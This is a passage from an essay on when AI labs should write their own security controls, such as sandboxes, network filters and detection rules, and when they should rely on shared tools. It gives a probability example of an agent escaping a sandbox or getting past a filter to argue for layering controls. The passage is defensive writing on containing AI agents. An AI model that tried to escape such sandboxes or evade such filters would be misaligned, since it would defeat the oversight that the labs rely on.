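A lab can adopt any of these remedies and still write its own controls, and sometimes it should. OpenAI could not find a Windows sandbox that suited a coding agent, and AISI could not find one that suited its evaluations. An ill-fitting product might have been worse in both cases, because users would have switched it off or worked around it. The people who make a product will usually have to write any control that enforces a rule specific to it, like Cowork's check on whose account receives the data.

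An organization may also want fewer features than the shared tool provides. If every feature of a virtual machine gives an agent more code to attack, a lab with good engineers could remove any it doesn't need, as Google did with OpenSSL. A smaller organization that made the same cuts might miss the shared tool's next security fix.

Detection is another good use for in-house work. The State Department's Big Yellow Taxi rule drew on the staff's knowledge of normal mailbox activity there, which no supplier had. If the rule had been wrong, the department would have been no worse off than without it, unless staff had relied on it and stopped looking elsewhere.

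By the same reasoning, it is safer for a lab to add its own control to a shared one than to replace the shared one. Suppose a certain agent has a 10% chance of escaping a shared sandbox and a 40% chance of getting past the lab's own network filter. Replacing the sandbox with the filter raises the risk from 10% to 40%. If the agent has to get past both, the risk is 4% when the two fail independently, and no more than 10% even when they share every weakness. So even a poor control can help, unless it opens a new route for attack, as TeleMessage's archive server did.

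An organization therefore has the strongest case for building its own control when no existing tool does the job, it has people who are good at both attacking and building such systems, and it can keep them on the work for years. The case is weakest for ciphers and other common parts that specialists have attacked for decades. A lab that meets all three conditions still needs outsiders to test what it builds, and publishing the tool is one way to attract them. AISI wrote Inspect for its own use and then published it. METR and Apollo now rely on it, so both have reason to report what breaks.
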